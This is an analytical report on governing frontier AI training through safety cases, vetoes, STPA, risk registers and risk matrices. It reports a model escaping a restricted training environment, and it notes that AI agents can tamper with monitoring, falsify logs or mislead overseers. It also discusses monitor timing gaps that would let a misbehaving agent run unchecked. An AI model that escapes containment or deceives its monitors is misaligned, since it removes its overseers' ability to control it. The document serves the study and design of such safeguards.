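5. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, staff carry out a prepared plan to pause every run it affects.

The review before a run is a dependency of order, and the plan for invalidating findings deals with a dependency of evidence. The plan distinguishes these guidelines from an ordinary approval procedure, in which an approval stays valid whatever people learn later. To carry out the plan, staff need accurate records of which runs rely on which evidence.

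Developers use models to write training data for other models and to score those models' answers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants staff to be able to trace every such use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, so that they can undo its influence. If that model had scored answers during the training of three others, all three might share its faults. Testers who used the same model to score their safety tests might not notice.

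The vetoes in the guidelines go further than OpenAI's earlier policy, because a head of safety who is outvoted can still stop the run. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, but top management can reject the advice, with a board committee overseeing the decision.

The three vetoes are not independent layers, though, because the reviewers read the same case, work for the same company and face the same release date. If the training team overlooked a flaw, the reviewers will probably all overlook it too. The dissenting report is the best protection against this, because its author is supposed to look where the team did not. 卜 adds that auditors should have enough access to check whether the case holds, which would help more if the auditors came from outside the company.

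### What is in force

Much of this was still an intention in September. OpenAI wrote the guidelines largely as things developers "should" do, called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and was still working on a framework to codify the practices. Staff had begun implementing the recommendations, according to 凤凰网, but OpenAI expected to keep changing them.

Some other gates are firmer. The 2025 policy commits OpenAI not to deploy a model with a "High" dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and to have such safeguards in place during development if the capability is "Critical". *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company considered this policy out of date and was preparing a new version. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy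 window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company also introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for its Astra model before wider internal use.

By 18 November, OpenAI had technical controls to go with these rules. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains models in environments without an internet connection, stops the work automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

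The law only partly covers the training stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses the company's duties under California's law and the EU's AI Act, applies to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, to models deployed internally that might get around human oversight. A regulator would therefore probably find it hard to penalise OpenAI for starting a training run without a dissenting report.

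### When every part works and the system is still unsafe

The dependencies described so far each involve something that fails, such as a test, a filter or a layer. Accidents also happen when every part works as designed but the combination is dangerous. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a method for finding such combinations. Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who criticised safety cases for encouraging one-sided reasoning, set it out with John Thomas in a 2018 handbook.

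The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what, with instructions running down and information coming back up. The diagram includes managers, rules and software. For each instruction, the analysts ask whether it would be dangerous to leave it out, give it, give it at the wrong time, or end it too soon or too late. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise and write a requirement to prevent it.

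At the chatbot company, one instruction is "suspend this account":

| Unsafe version | How it could happen with everything working |
|---|---|
| Nobody suspends the account | The monitoring team expects customer support to do it, and customer support expects the monitoring team to |
| Staff suspend an account they should have left alone | Vaccine researchers share a login that looks suspicious, and after complaints a manager exempts all universities from monitoring |
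| Staff suspend it too late | Alerts wait until morning, and the attacker needs only one night |
| The suspension ends too soon | It lapses after 24 hours, before anyone has read the conversations |

Account monitoring could pass its own test in all four cases because it flagged the right pattern each time. The calculation for the three layers would also leave out these problems unless the company defined "failure" to include what people do after an alert.

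The same questions expose a possible weakness in OpenAI's automatic pause. If answering an alert means only pressing a button, an engineer who does not want to lose a night's training can press it and investigate in the morning. The run would then continue overnight without investigation, even though the monitor and the software worked and nobody broke a rule. A better requirement would let the run continue only if a named person records why the alert is false. The procedure eWeek described in August comes close, because staff had 30 minutes to confirm that an alert was a false alarm before the flagged process stopped.

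刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, describes the 30 minutes instead as the target for raising an alert once the monitoring system detects something suspicious. If both limits apply, a misbehaving agent could run for an hour before anything stops it, even when both are met, and checking each limit separately would not reveal this.

STPA can also feed directly into gates. In *STPA and Requirement Decomposition for Assurance*, King, Van Orden and Waters (2026), who work for the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, map its results onto the reviews of an American military programme. The first review, which settles the system's requirements, covers the hazards and the control structure. By the preliminary design review, the unsafe instructions should be shaping the architecture, and by the critical design review, the engineers should have assigned requirements and design limits to particular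 parts. The team verifies the safety mechanisms around the test readiness review. At the final audits, it traces each hazard through a requirement to a test, so an engineer who changes a test can see which hazard it concerns. King and colleagues propose this scheme but report no results from using it.

For AI, the control structure has to extend beyond the company. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay named after Leveson's book, adds regulators, courts and the public as controllers, and considers whether each controller can observe, understand, decide and act. A company observes its model mostly through logs, so it cannot reliably observe a model that can falsify them. A regulator may receive good information but have too few staff to interpret it. The essay, whose author modelled loss-of-control risks for the British government, also notes that an AI agent, unlike the equipment of older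 industries such as oil platforms, can act on the people and systems controlling it, for example by tampering with monitoring or misleading its overseers. One breach can then make the next easier, and analysts have to treat the model as a possible opponent as well as something to control.

STPA does not produce a probability, so a company cannot use it to show that its residual risk is below its tolerance. It is also limited by the analysts' imagination, much as a list of assumptions is. But it has the advantage of requiring analysts to examine the points where people hand work to each other, which tests of the model alone do not cover.

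### What gates cost

The most obvious drawback is delay. OpenAI wrote that its new safeguards "required substantial engineering work" and that it "incurred great cost", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after the two-week pause. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing the monitored work requires. With a fixed supply of chips, a ten-week run could take up to about twelve weeks.

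Gates also delay safety research. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI assessed each workload before letting it resume, and that many had to wait until engineers had moved them to upgraded environments. The company moved safety and alignment work first, which is sensible because later gates may require the results of that work.

A company that stops alone is also at a disadvantage in other ways. 刘 notes that OpenAI slowed down while competitors kept going and investors were complaining that its quarterly revenue had grown by only 18%. Lehane argues that voluntary commitments are not enough for AI-accelerated development, and calls for mandatory national rules and shared standards for when to slow or stop. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a later proposal under which every developer would have to show adequate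 safeguards before passing agreed thresholds. The proposal does not specify the acceptance criteria, namely where the first threshold would lie and how a developer would pass it.

Tests that delay a model's release create pressure to pass it. Months before the July incident, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The warning was effectively a dissenting report, but nobody was required to answer it. The guidelines would require a response and give several people a veto. They would also hold the leaders responsible for a run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews.

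A right to object is of little use if people are afraid to use it. Korbak and colleagues wrote their letter after OpenAI dismissed them, and they fear that the dismissals have made former colleagues reluctant to speak. One of the three, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. The Associated Press reported in October that OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and denied that the firings concerned safety or speaking out. Whichever account is right, whoever writes the next dissenting report will have the episode in mind. OpenAI could test whether the procedure works by counting how often a dissenting report or a veto changes a run. A count of zero over a year would mean either that the safety cases are excellent or that people have stopped objecting.

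Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer has met its own safety standards or why it has paused a training run. 刘 cites users who asked what evidence would show that OpenAI had met its standards, and others who suspected that a "safety pause" could be a convenient explanation for a training run that was going badly. An outside auditor with access to the case, the dissent and the response could address both concerns.

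The remaining drawback is that a checklist can give false comfort. In September, weeks after OpenAI had announced tighter isolation, another model escaped a restricted training environment and the mechanism for stopping it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company paused training again. A checklist that recorded only whether a stop mechanism was installed would have marked that requirement as met.

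Part of the remedy is to write each condition of a gate as something that must be true now instead of a task that someone once completed. "Filter tested" becomes "the filter now running is the version that passed", and "Stop mechanism installed" becomes "in a drill this week, it stopped the model's output within 35 seconds". These conditions take more work because somebody has to keep checking them. A company can do that for perhaps a dozen conditions, so it should reserve them for steps that are hard to reverse, such as giving a model access to the internet or letting it train its successor.

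## Risk registers and the limits of scoring

A company might recheck a dozen gate conditions every week, but it will have identified many more risks. Some matter only if circumstances change, and others have no safeguard yet. A risk register lists them all in one place so that nobody forgets them between reviews.

### What a register holds

ENISA's *Risk Registers*, a reference page from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes what a risk register usually contains. Staff describe and assess each risk when they identify it. They record who is accountable, what that person must do and when the next review is due. Later, they add the dates when they finished the work and closed the entry.

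Bengio and colleagues define a register similarly. They write that registers are fairly common in many industries, including cybersecurity, and that organisations sometimes use them to meet regulatory requirements. They do not name any AI developer that keeps one.

Campos and colleagues want AI developers to keep a register continuously up to date, so that any employee can look up the status of a risk. They suggest six fields:

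- the risk's owner
- its level before and after safeguards, for the company's riskiest model
- the key risk indicators that staff track
- the state of the safeguards, with their key control indicators
- a mapping from each level of the risk indicators to the safeguards it requires and the residual risk that should remain
- an action plan with deadlines, responsibilities and resources

The public knows little about whether developers do this. Stelling and colleagues audited twelve companies' frameworks and found that only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners, and that seven companies scored 10% or less on ownership. OpenAI and NVIDIA scored highest on tracking risks, at 75% each. For OpenAI, the auditors cite its investment in tests that show whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Such tests supply a figure for a risk register but do not make anyone responsible for the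 risk.

A company could keep an excellent internal register without mentioning it in its framework. The G7's voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers would be a convenient place to ask about these registers. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the scheme gives companies a standard structure for describing their practices, and its first round produced 25 reports. A company could disclose how many entries its register has, and how many are past their review date, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

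### One entry in full

The entry below uses the six fields for the chatbot company and adds a review date and a list of related entries. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The chatbot gives someone enough help to carry out a biological attack. |
| Owner | The head of product, who can withdraw the chatbot. |
| Level before safeguards | About 10% per year (range 1% to 60%). |
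| Level after safeguards | About 0.1% per year (range 0.01% to 0.9%). The company's tolerance is 0.1%. |
| Key risk indicator | With the filter off, the model scores 45% on the specialists' test of weapons-related skills. |
| Safeguards and key control indicator | The filter is running. It let through none of 30,000 independent test questions, so its failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. |
| Mapping | At a score of 40% to 60%, the filter may fail on 1 question in 10,000. Above 60%, it may fail on 1 in 30,000. Either should leave a residual risk of about 0.1%. |
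| Action plan | By 31 January, a second group of specialists estimates the number of attackers. By 28 February, testers add ten languages to the test set. Both have funding. |
| Next review | 1 March, or at once if the score passes 60% or anyone confirms a dangerous answer. |
| Related entries | Theft of the model; failure of account monitoring, which uses the same language model as the filter. |

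The head of product owns the risk because owners need the power to act. Campos and colleagues want senior managers to own the risks that their decisions create, and a separate chief risk officer to challenge those managers. If the head of model safety owned this risk but could not delay a release, they could only remind others to act on it.

The range after safeguards extends to nine times the tolerance. It comes from the specialists' uncertainty about how many people would try and how many would succeed, assuming the filter only just meets its limit. An entry listing only 0.1% would have suggested that the company had nothing left to do. The range gives a reason for the first item in the action plan.

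Staff also use the entry between reviews. Suppose testers find in January that the next version of the model scores 63%. At that score, the mapping allows the filter to fail on only 1 question in 30,000, but the existing test supports only 1 in 10,000. The head of product has to either hold the release until the filter gets through about 90,000 attempts without a failure, or add another safeguard and recalculate.

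Many registers get less attention than this. AB magazine's *Keeping risk registers relevant*, an article about hotels and restaurants, says that organisations typically review theirs once or twice a year. That is frequent enough for risks that change slowly, such as credit exposure, but a fault in a walk-in chiller can make food unsafe before the end of a shift. A chatbot has both kinds of risk. The number of would-be attackers may change over years, but a new jailbreak can spread in a day, so the entry above can reopen before its review date.

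### Singapore's register for AI agents

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) contains a detailed public example of a risk register. Its framework for organisations that use AI agents includes a draft register of 46 risks, with suggested controls for each. Khoo and Foo work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

Each risk combines a part of an agent system, a way it can fail and a resulting harm. For example, the entry on prompt injection combines the agent's ability to search the internet, manipulation by an outsider and a data leak. In prompt injection, a web page contains instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's.

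An organisation then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and sets a minimum for each of the two scores. Only risks that reach both minimums require controls from the list. For an imaginary research assistant, Khoo and colleagues set minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which cut 38 applicable risks to 10. Those 10 risks require 17 controls.

Leaving out lower-scoring risks is a practical way to avoid adding dozens of controls to a simple tool, but it is dangerous for rare catastrophes. A risk with the maximum impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 would drop out. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a biological attack would almost certainly drop out too, however many people the attack might kill. An organisation could correct this by keeping every risk with an impact of 5, whatever its likelihood.

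In the worked example, missing evidence also leads to low scores. The research assistant gets 2 out of 5 for the likelihood of failures that nobody can reconstruct, with the explanation "Possible in theory, but no demonstrated failures so far". Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only those risks that academic research or industry cases support. Campos and colleagues reverse the burden of proof. A developer could leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply, and would have to document why. The Singapore rule is reasonable for an office buying a research assistant. A company building the most capable models needs the stricter rule, because its models could cause harms that have not happened before and so have no case studies.

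The framework also shows how easily a register can become inconsistent with the work that relies on it. The list of ten risks for the research assistant includes two whose numbers are not in the register and two that the detailed scoring marks as irrelevant. A second example, a coding agent, has 48 applicable risks, two more than the register contains. The most likely explanation is that someone revised the register after the examples were written. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

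### Errors in risk matrices

Many organisations combine the two scores in a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating or colour, and staff deal with the risks in red cells first. Bengio and colleagues report that some AI developers include basic matrices in their frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice also allows them, even with entries as rough as "unlikely" and "high".

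Matrices are popular because they are quick. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes for risk practitioners, considers them very effective for getting and presenting timely results from a workshop, but warns that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings.

Some of the errors do not depend on the user. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. Suppose a matrix has a boundary between likelihood bands at 10% and a single severity band for losses of $10 million to $100 million. A 9% chance of losing $90 million has an expected loss of $8.1 million. An 11% chance of losing $11 million has an expected loss of about $1.2 million. Both are in the same severity band, but the second is in the higher likelihood band, so it gets the higher rating even though its expected loss is about a seventh of the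 first's.

This ranking is even worse if a manager gives rare disasters more weight than their expected loss alone would justify, because the risk with the lower rating also has the larger possible loss.

When likely risks tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe, a matrix can do worse than chance. The table uses a matrix that divides likelihood at 50% and losses at $50 million. A risk is green if it is below both lines, red if above both, and amber otherwise.

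| Yearly chance | Loss | Expected loss | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $65 million | $6.5 million | Amber |
| 30% | $45 million | $13.5 million | Green |
| 40% | $35 million | $14 million | Green |
| 65% | $10 million | $6.5 million | Amber |

Each green risk has more than twice the expected loss of each amber one. A manager choosing between a green risk and an amber one by colour would always pick the smaller risk, while a coin toss would pick the larger one half of the time. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such conditions, which the blog Eight to Late (2009) points out are quite common. The chatbot company faces them because wrong answers are frequent and mostly harmless, while an attack is unlikely but could kill many people.

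Matrices also give many risks the same rating. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example fewer than one in ten. He concluded that managers cannot allocate money effectively using the matrix's categories.

Multiplying the likelihood and severity scores does not solve the problem, because a score from 1 to 5 is *ordinal*, which means it gives an order but not the distance between steps. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes how risk matrices became so common that people use them without question. Suppose each step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase. A risk with a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5 scores 5, and one with a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 3 scores 6. Counting both scales, the first risk is four steps above the minimum and the second is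 three, so the first has ten times the expected harm despite its lower score. With tenfold steps, staff should add the scores instead.

People introduce further errors when they choose the scores. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites an analysis by Douglas Hubbard, a critic of common risk methods, in which 75% of responses on five-point scales were 3 or 4. A five-point scale may therefore do little more than divide risks into two groups. The blog also cites research showing that readers differ widely over what verbal labels mean, even when they have guidelines.

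For advanced AI, the most serious fault of a risk matrix is that its cells do not show how uncertain an estimate is. If staff can say only that a probability lies between 0.01% and 5%, the whole range fits in the cell for "below 10%". With a loss of $90 million, the expected loss could be anywhere from $9,000 to $4.5 million. A well-measured risk of 2% would be in the same cell. The company can decide now whether to accept the measured risk, but it may do better to pay for a test before deciding on the uncertain one.

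A matrix is still useful for sorting a long list of risks in a first meeting, if staff treat the result as a draft. Cox recommends caution and a careful explanation of the judgements behind each rating, not a ban. The matrix should not determine which risks get funding or which model a company releases.

### Recording risks that nobody can score

Ziosi and colleagues note that established standards do not require a single value for each risk. They also find little specific guidance on how AI developers should present estimates that are usable but still show the uncertainty. What to write depends on what staff know:

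| What staff know | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible limits for the probability | A range and the reasons for both ends | "0.01% to 0.9% per year; the number of attackers accounts for much of the range." |
| What the harm would look like, but not its cost | A scenario with a limit on its probability | "At most a 1% chance per year that the chatbot helps someone shut down a hospital's computers." |
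| Too little for a useful estimate, but a test would help | The gap, the test, its date and what to do meanwhile | "We do not know whether people can get a dangerous method by giving the chatbot research papers to combine. Trial by 31 March. Until then, it will not combine papers on listed topics." |
| Only that something looks odd | A question on a separate list | "Why does the model refuse less often late in long conversations?" |

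The third example draws on Campos and colleagues, who point out that a model able to process long documents can become more dangerous through what users show it, even if it learned nothing dangerous in training.

Before paying for a test, staff should work out how much they could learn from it. By the rule of three, if 30 volunteers without training in biology all failed at a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, up to about 10% of similar people might still succeed. If the company's decision depends on whether the success rate is above 1%, it could run this trial and mark the entry as "tested" despite having learned little that helps it decide.

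Open questions have a separate list because a register's fields discourage people from reporting. An engineer who has noticed something odd cannot supply a level, an indicator and an action plan, and so may report nothing. On the separate list, the engineer only has to write the question, and a manager adds a name and a date for an answer. Without a date, awkward questions would be left on the list unanswered. Once someone can describe a possible harm, the question moves to the register, even if nobody can estimate its probability.

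Few companies have published a process for bringing newly discovered risks into their analysis. In the audit by Stelling and colleagues, ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this criterion. Meta scored highest, at 75%, but its process starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, so a model that helps with half of one would not trigger it.

### The illusion of control

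In *MIS and Illusions of Control* (2011), the management scholar Helga Drummond argues that risk registers can mislead managers even when staff fill them in diligently. A register contains only the risks that somebody wrote down, but she argues that managers come to treat it as the organisation's actual situation. She writes that careful use of a register, which in theory should almost eliminate unpleasant surprises, may instead produce an illusion of control.

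Her earlier work suggests why the illusion can do harm. In *The Politics of Risk*, a study of the failed £80 million IT project Taurus, Drummond (1996) concluded that the balance of power between decision-makers ultimately determined which risks they accepted, and that risk analysis may have made matters worse by encouraging them to continue. A register at an AI company could have the same effect. If nobody can overrule a head of product who wants to release a model, a tidy entry may only make the release look careful.

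Registers are also more likely to include risks that are easy to name. A study of college governance from City of Glasgow College found that a global pandemic appeared on colleges' risk registers only in 2020. One college had mentioned a coronavirus pandemic in its business continuity plan some time before, but had not added it to the register that its board used. AI companies' frameworks likewise concentrate on a few established categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, while a harm that builds up through millions of ordinary conversations is harder to record as a single entry.

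AXELOS, a publisher of management guidance, warns that people may think they have managed a risk when they have only identified it. It adds that a long list does not show how risks or controls are connected, and recommends *bow-tie* diagrams, which place a risk between its causes and its consequences and mark the controls. Using the "related entries" field to show connections takes less effort, but it works only if somebody follows the references.

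Drummond's argument, which draws on sociology and psychology, shows how registers could mislead but does not measure how often they do. Two replies appeared in the same journal. *Mirage Or Implementation Pitfalls* (Liu, 2011) defended registers as an effective tool. *The Risk of Risk Registers* (Budzier, 2011) emphasized managing discourse instead of tools. That emphasis fits the chatbot example, where the second estimate of attackers is useful mainly because it gives specialists a reason to disagree.

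The best defence of registers is that they record who is responsible for each risk and what the company knew about it, which is useful even without scores. If an employee warns that nobody is monitoring a model during tests, as two at OpenAI did before the July 2026 incident, executives can forget a conversation more easily than an overdue register entry with one of their names on it. When that person leaves, a successor can see what the company knew and what it had promised to do. *Risk Registers Structuring Data Collection to Develop Risk Intelligence*, by Leva, Balfe and colleagues, describes an electricity company that built a company-wide register with a consistent data structure. The paper identifies ways to extend the register, such as adding up risks across the business and supporting checks on safeguards. Two of its authors worked for the company, and a single case cannot show that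 the company became safer, but a shared data structure does make checks on safeguards possible.

Assigning a risk to an owner helps only if that person takes responsibility for it in practice. *Does risk matter?* found that in most of the information systems projects it examined, most formally identified risks had no owner and received no treatment. An AI company can check whether its own risks have effective owners by choosing ten register entries at random each quarter and asking each owner, without warning, what the risk is, what they last did about it and what would make them stop a release. If the owner cannot answer, the risk has no effective owner, however it is rated.

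## Evidence from engineering and project management

Engineers and project managers have used requirements, risk registers and formal reviews for decades, so researchers can compare projects that relied on them heavily with projects that did not. They cannot yet do the same for AI companies, because there are few of them and they have used these methods for only a few years. The research on these projects is fairly encouraging about requirements and verification and less so about risk management. Nearly all of it measures outcomes such as cost, on-time delivery and customer satisfaction, which reveal little about safety.

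### A survey of 148 mostly military projects

*The Business Case for Systems Engineering Study* (Elm and Goldenson, 2012) surveyed 148 projects about their use of systems engineering, the work of defining what a complex product must do, dividing it into parts and checking that the parts work together. American defence companies ran most of the projects, and the median contract value across all projects was $50.5 million. Respondents answered 82 questions about whether their project had particular documents and procedures, such as acceptance criteria for requirements, and how good these were.

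In the same questionnaire, respondents reported their projects' cost, schedule and technical results, including how satisfied they thought the customer was. Elm and Goldenson combined these answers into a performance score, then sorted the projects into three groups by performance and three by how much systems engineering each had done. The top performance group included 15% of the projects that did the least systems engineering and 57% of those that did the most.

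To measure the strength of such a relationship, Elm and Goldenson used a statistic called gamma:

gamma = (P − Q) ÷ (P + Q)

P is the number of pairs of projects in which the one with more systems engineering also performed better, and Q is the number in which it performed worse. Pairs that tie on either measure do not count. The gamma for systems engineering as a whole was 0.49, so the project with more of it performed better in about 75% of the pairs that counted, compared with the 50% expected if there were no relationship.

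| Practice | Top performers among projects that did least | Top performers among projects that did most | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems engineering | 15% | 57% | 0.49 |
| Requirements | 21% | 58% | 0.44 |
| Verification | 16% | 54% | 0.43 |
| Configuration management (keeping track of versions) | 17% | 47% | 0.38 |
| Validation | 17% | 56% | 0.33 |
| Risk management | 24% | 43% | 0.21 |

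Of the eleven practices, risk management ranked above only the use of mixed teams. Elm and Goldenson suggest that most projects already managed risk well, leaving little variation to explain their results. This is doubtful, because the scores for verification were spread almost identically and verification's gamma was twice as high. Managers may instead put more effort into risk management when a project is in danger, which would hide some of its benefit.

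The survey also found that systems engineering was more strongly associated with performance on harder projects. Gamma for all systems engineering was 0.34 among the less challenging half of the projects and 0.62 among the more challenging half. In the harder half, only 8% of the projects that did the least systems engineering were top performers, compared with 62% of those that did the most. For risk management, gamma was 0.18 in the easier half and 0.24 in the harder half, and neither value was clearly distinguishable from chance.

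A project in this survey could count as "challenging" even if its technology was well understood, because the measure includes a large budget, a long contract, incomplete requirements and big changes to the budget or schedule, as well as a lack of technical precedent. Some of these can result from poor systems engineering. A team that wrote its requirements badly might have to change its contract repeatedly, and its project would then count as challenging. That could make systems engineering look especially important in difficult projects.

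The sample was also far from random. The researchers' e-mails reached more than 10,000 members of two professional societies but led to only 179 invitations. A committee of interested engineers recruited other respondents through their own companies. The typical project scored 3.58 for performance, where 3 means on schedule, on budget and meeting its technical requirements. Elm and Goldenson accept that they cannot generalise this high score to other military projects. They argue that the relationships still hold if any bias is consistent across the sample, but it might not be. For example, if companies left out projects that had excellent paperwork and still failed, the relationship would look stronger than it is.

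### Whether risk management helps

The evidence on risk management comes largely from projects to build or install computer systems, which often run late and over budget. *Does risk management contribute to IT project success?* (De Bakker, Boonstra and Wortmann, 2010) reviewed the studies for and against the value of risk management and checked whether its assumptions hold. *Risk management does (not) contribute to project success* (De Bakker, 2009) found the evidence from the previous ten years inconclusive and still anecdotal, and much of it described how risk management is supposed to work rather than how people use it.

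One assumption is that managers who learn of a risk will act on it. De Bakker cites research in which managers denied, avoided or ignored risks, or put off responding to them. Cranfield University's *Bridging the risk gap* reports that 28% of the risks its researchers identified were familiar and credible, but nobody was actively managing them.

The standard risk management process also depends on someone being able to estimate how likely each risk is. De Bakker concludes that the usual sequence of identifying, analysing and controlling risks cannot manage uncertainties that have no known probability distribution. Many of the worst dangers from AI are of this kind, so his conclusion counts against relying on the standard process for them, but not against using hedges, which don't require a probability estimate.

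Projects often don't follow the standard risk management process. In *Risk management, project success, and technological uncertainty*, Raz, Shenhar and Dvir collected data on over 100 Israeli projects in various industries to examine how much managers used risk management and how helpful it was. They observe that managers use its tools too little. De Bakker cites their study among those showing that teams skip some steps and don't follow the prescribed order. A survey that finds no benefit may therefore have tested a process different from the one that advocates of risk management recommend.

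Zwikael and Ahn reach a more positive conclusion in *The Effectiveness of Risk Management*. They surveyed 701 project managers and their supervisors in seven industries in New Zealand, Israel and Japan between 2002 and 2007. Riskier projects tended to be less successful, but even moderate risk planning reduced this effect. If that is right, a company gains something from a basic process and may not need an elaborate one. But the survey measured perceived risk, and it can show only that planning and success were correlated.

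An earlier study, *Planning Effort as an Effective Risk Management Tool* (Zwikael and Sadeh, 2007), suggests that ordinary planning may matter more than special risk tools. The researchers questioned 202 people at 19 project management workshops in Israel about their recent projects. To their surprise, projects that had looked risky at the start did no worse than others. They attribute this result to better planning. Managers of high-risk projects put significantly more effort into planning scope, cost, quality and staffing, but not significantly more into risk management.

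In high-risk projects, better plans were associated with smaller cost and schedule overruns, better technical performance and more satisfied customers. In low-risk projects, they made no difference to overruns. This agrees with Elm and Goldenson's finding that careful engineering matters most in hard projects, but it shares a weakness with that finding. The same person rated a project's plan, risk and outcome, and rated the initial risk after knowing how the project had turned out. Someone whose project succeeded may well remember its plan as better than it was.

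The best causal evidence comes from an experiment with 53 project groups. *The communicative effect of risk identification on project success* (de Bakker, Boonstra and Wortmann, 2014) found that identifying risks improved both an objective measure of success and the members' own view of it, and that communication within the group played a crucial part. De Bakker's doctoral thesis, *Dialogue on risk effects of project risk management on project success*, specifies that the benefit came when the group discussed the risks.

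This experiment avoids many of the problems with surveys, but it tested one activity, not a whole system of registers, scores and reviews. It also suggests that a company could lose much of the benefit by having one employee fill in the register alone. At the chatbot company, the specialists, the engineers who run the filter and the head of product would need to go through the entry together.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

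A *premortem* is a way to start such a discussion. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes how team members assume that the project they are planning has just failed, then think of plausible reasons why. This is meant to make it safe for people with doubts to speak up while the team can still change the plan. Someone who would hesitate to tell the head of product that the filter is weak may find it easier to give a weak filter as the reason for an imaginary failure.

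Premortems are one way to bring out unstated assumptions. If the chatbot company's staff were asked to imagine that an attack had happened even though the filter passed its test, they might think of apps that bypass the filter, and so notice an assumption that nobody had written down.

The original evidence for premortems is narrower than many accounts suggest. Collins's *The premortem* traces it to a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good, and extra reasons don't help a team if they are far-fetched. Klein nevertheless presented the result as an improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly.

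Collins also covers a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins with 178 students. According to *Improving Planning*, a thesis on premortems, the technique can reduce overconfidence and help people think of more reasons why a plan might not succeed. Lower confidence is useful only if people were too confident before, and it doesn't show that the plan will go better.

Gandhi (2021) studied what people do after a premortem, in three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants in total. (Researchers preregister a study by recording their plans before collecting data, so that they can't choose a convenient analysis later.) Some participants did a premortem, while others imagined success, imagined an unspecified outcome or did no exercise. The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also made people more likely to blame outcomes on factors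 outside their control, such as bad luck. The groups did not differ in whether they took action to improve their results.

These participants were thinking about outcomes that mattered to them as individuals, and a team with authority over a plan might behave differently. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten such teams, with 68 members, early in a year-long project. On average, each team thought of 17.8 reasons the project might fail and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons involved overly complex games, but surprisingly few teams simplified their designs. The study had no comparison group, so we do not know how many problems the teams would have found in an ordinary meeting.

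Evidence from industry is more favourable to premortems but less independent. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects at Savannah River, a nuclear site. Its task team strongly endorsed the technique for identifying risks. However, the site had singled out premortems as a success before the review began, and identifying risks does not show that accidents were avoided.

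A premortem can also conflict with the record-keeping that other methods require. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about premortems in government, warn that the results may leak, and that participants may use the exercise to water down a plan or delay it in a futile attempt to remove all risk. They therefore held premortems quietly, with a trusted group and no written record. That may have helped people speak freely, but nobody could later check whether their warnings had led to anything. An AI company could compromise by keeping the discussion private and recording only the resulting assumptions and tasks, without naming who raised them.

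Premortems take little effort and probably help people find more possible problems. The weak point is the follow-up. The chatbot company could require the head of product to answer each serious reason for failure in writing within a week, with either a change to the plan or an explanation for not changing it.

### What it would mean for a safety case to work

Safety cases are harder to evaluate than premortems because people disagree about what safety cases are supposed to achieve. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill wrote a study for NASA on what it means for a safety case to "work". A safety case might lead engineers to find a fault, help a regulator reject a bad design, or reduce the number of accidents. Evidence for one of these benefits is not evidence for the others. The oil platform operator that discovered its missing shutdown valves got the first benefit, but the Nimrod's safety case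 failed to provide it.

Examples like these show what can happen but not how often it happens. People tend to remember a safety case that found a £6 million problem or preceded a fatal fire, while hundreds of others may have changed nothing. To estimate the average effect of safety cases, researchers would need to follow a set of installations chosen before anyone knew the outcomes.

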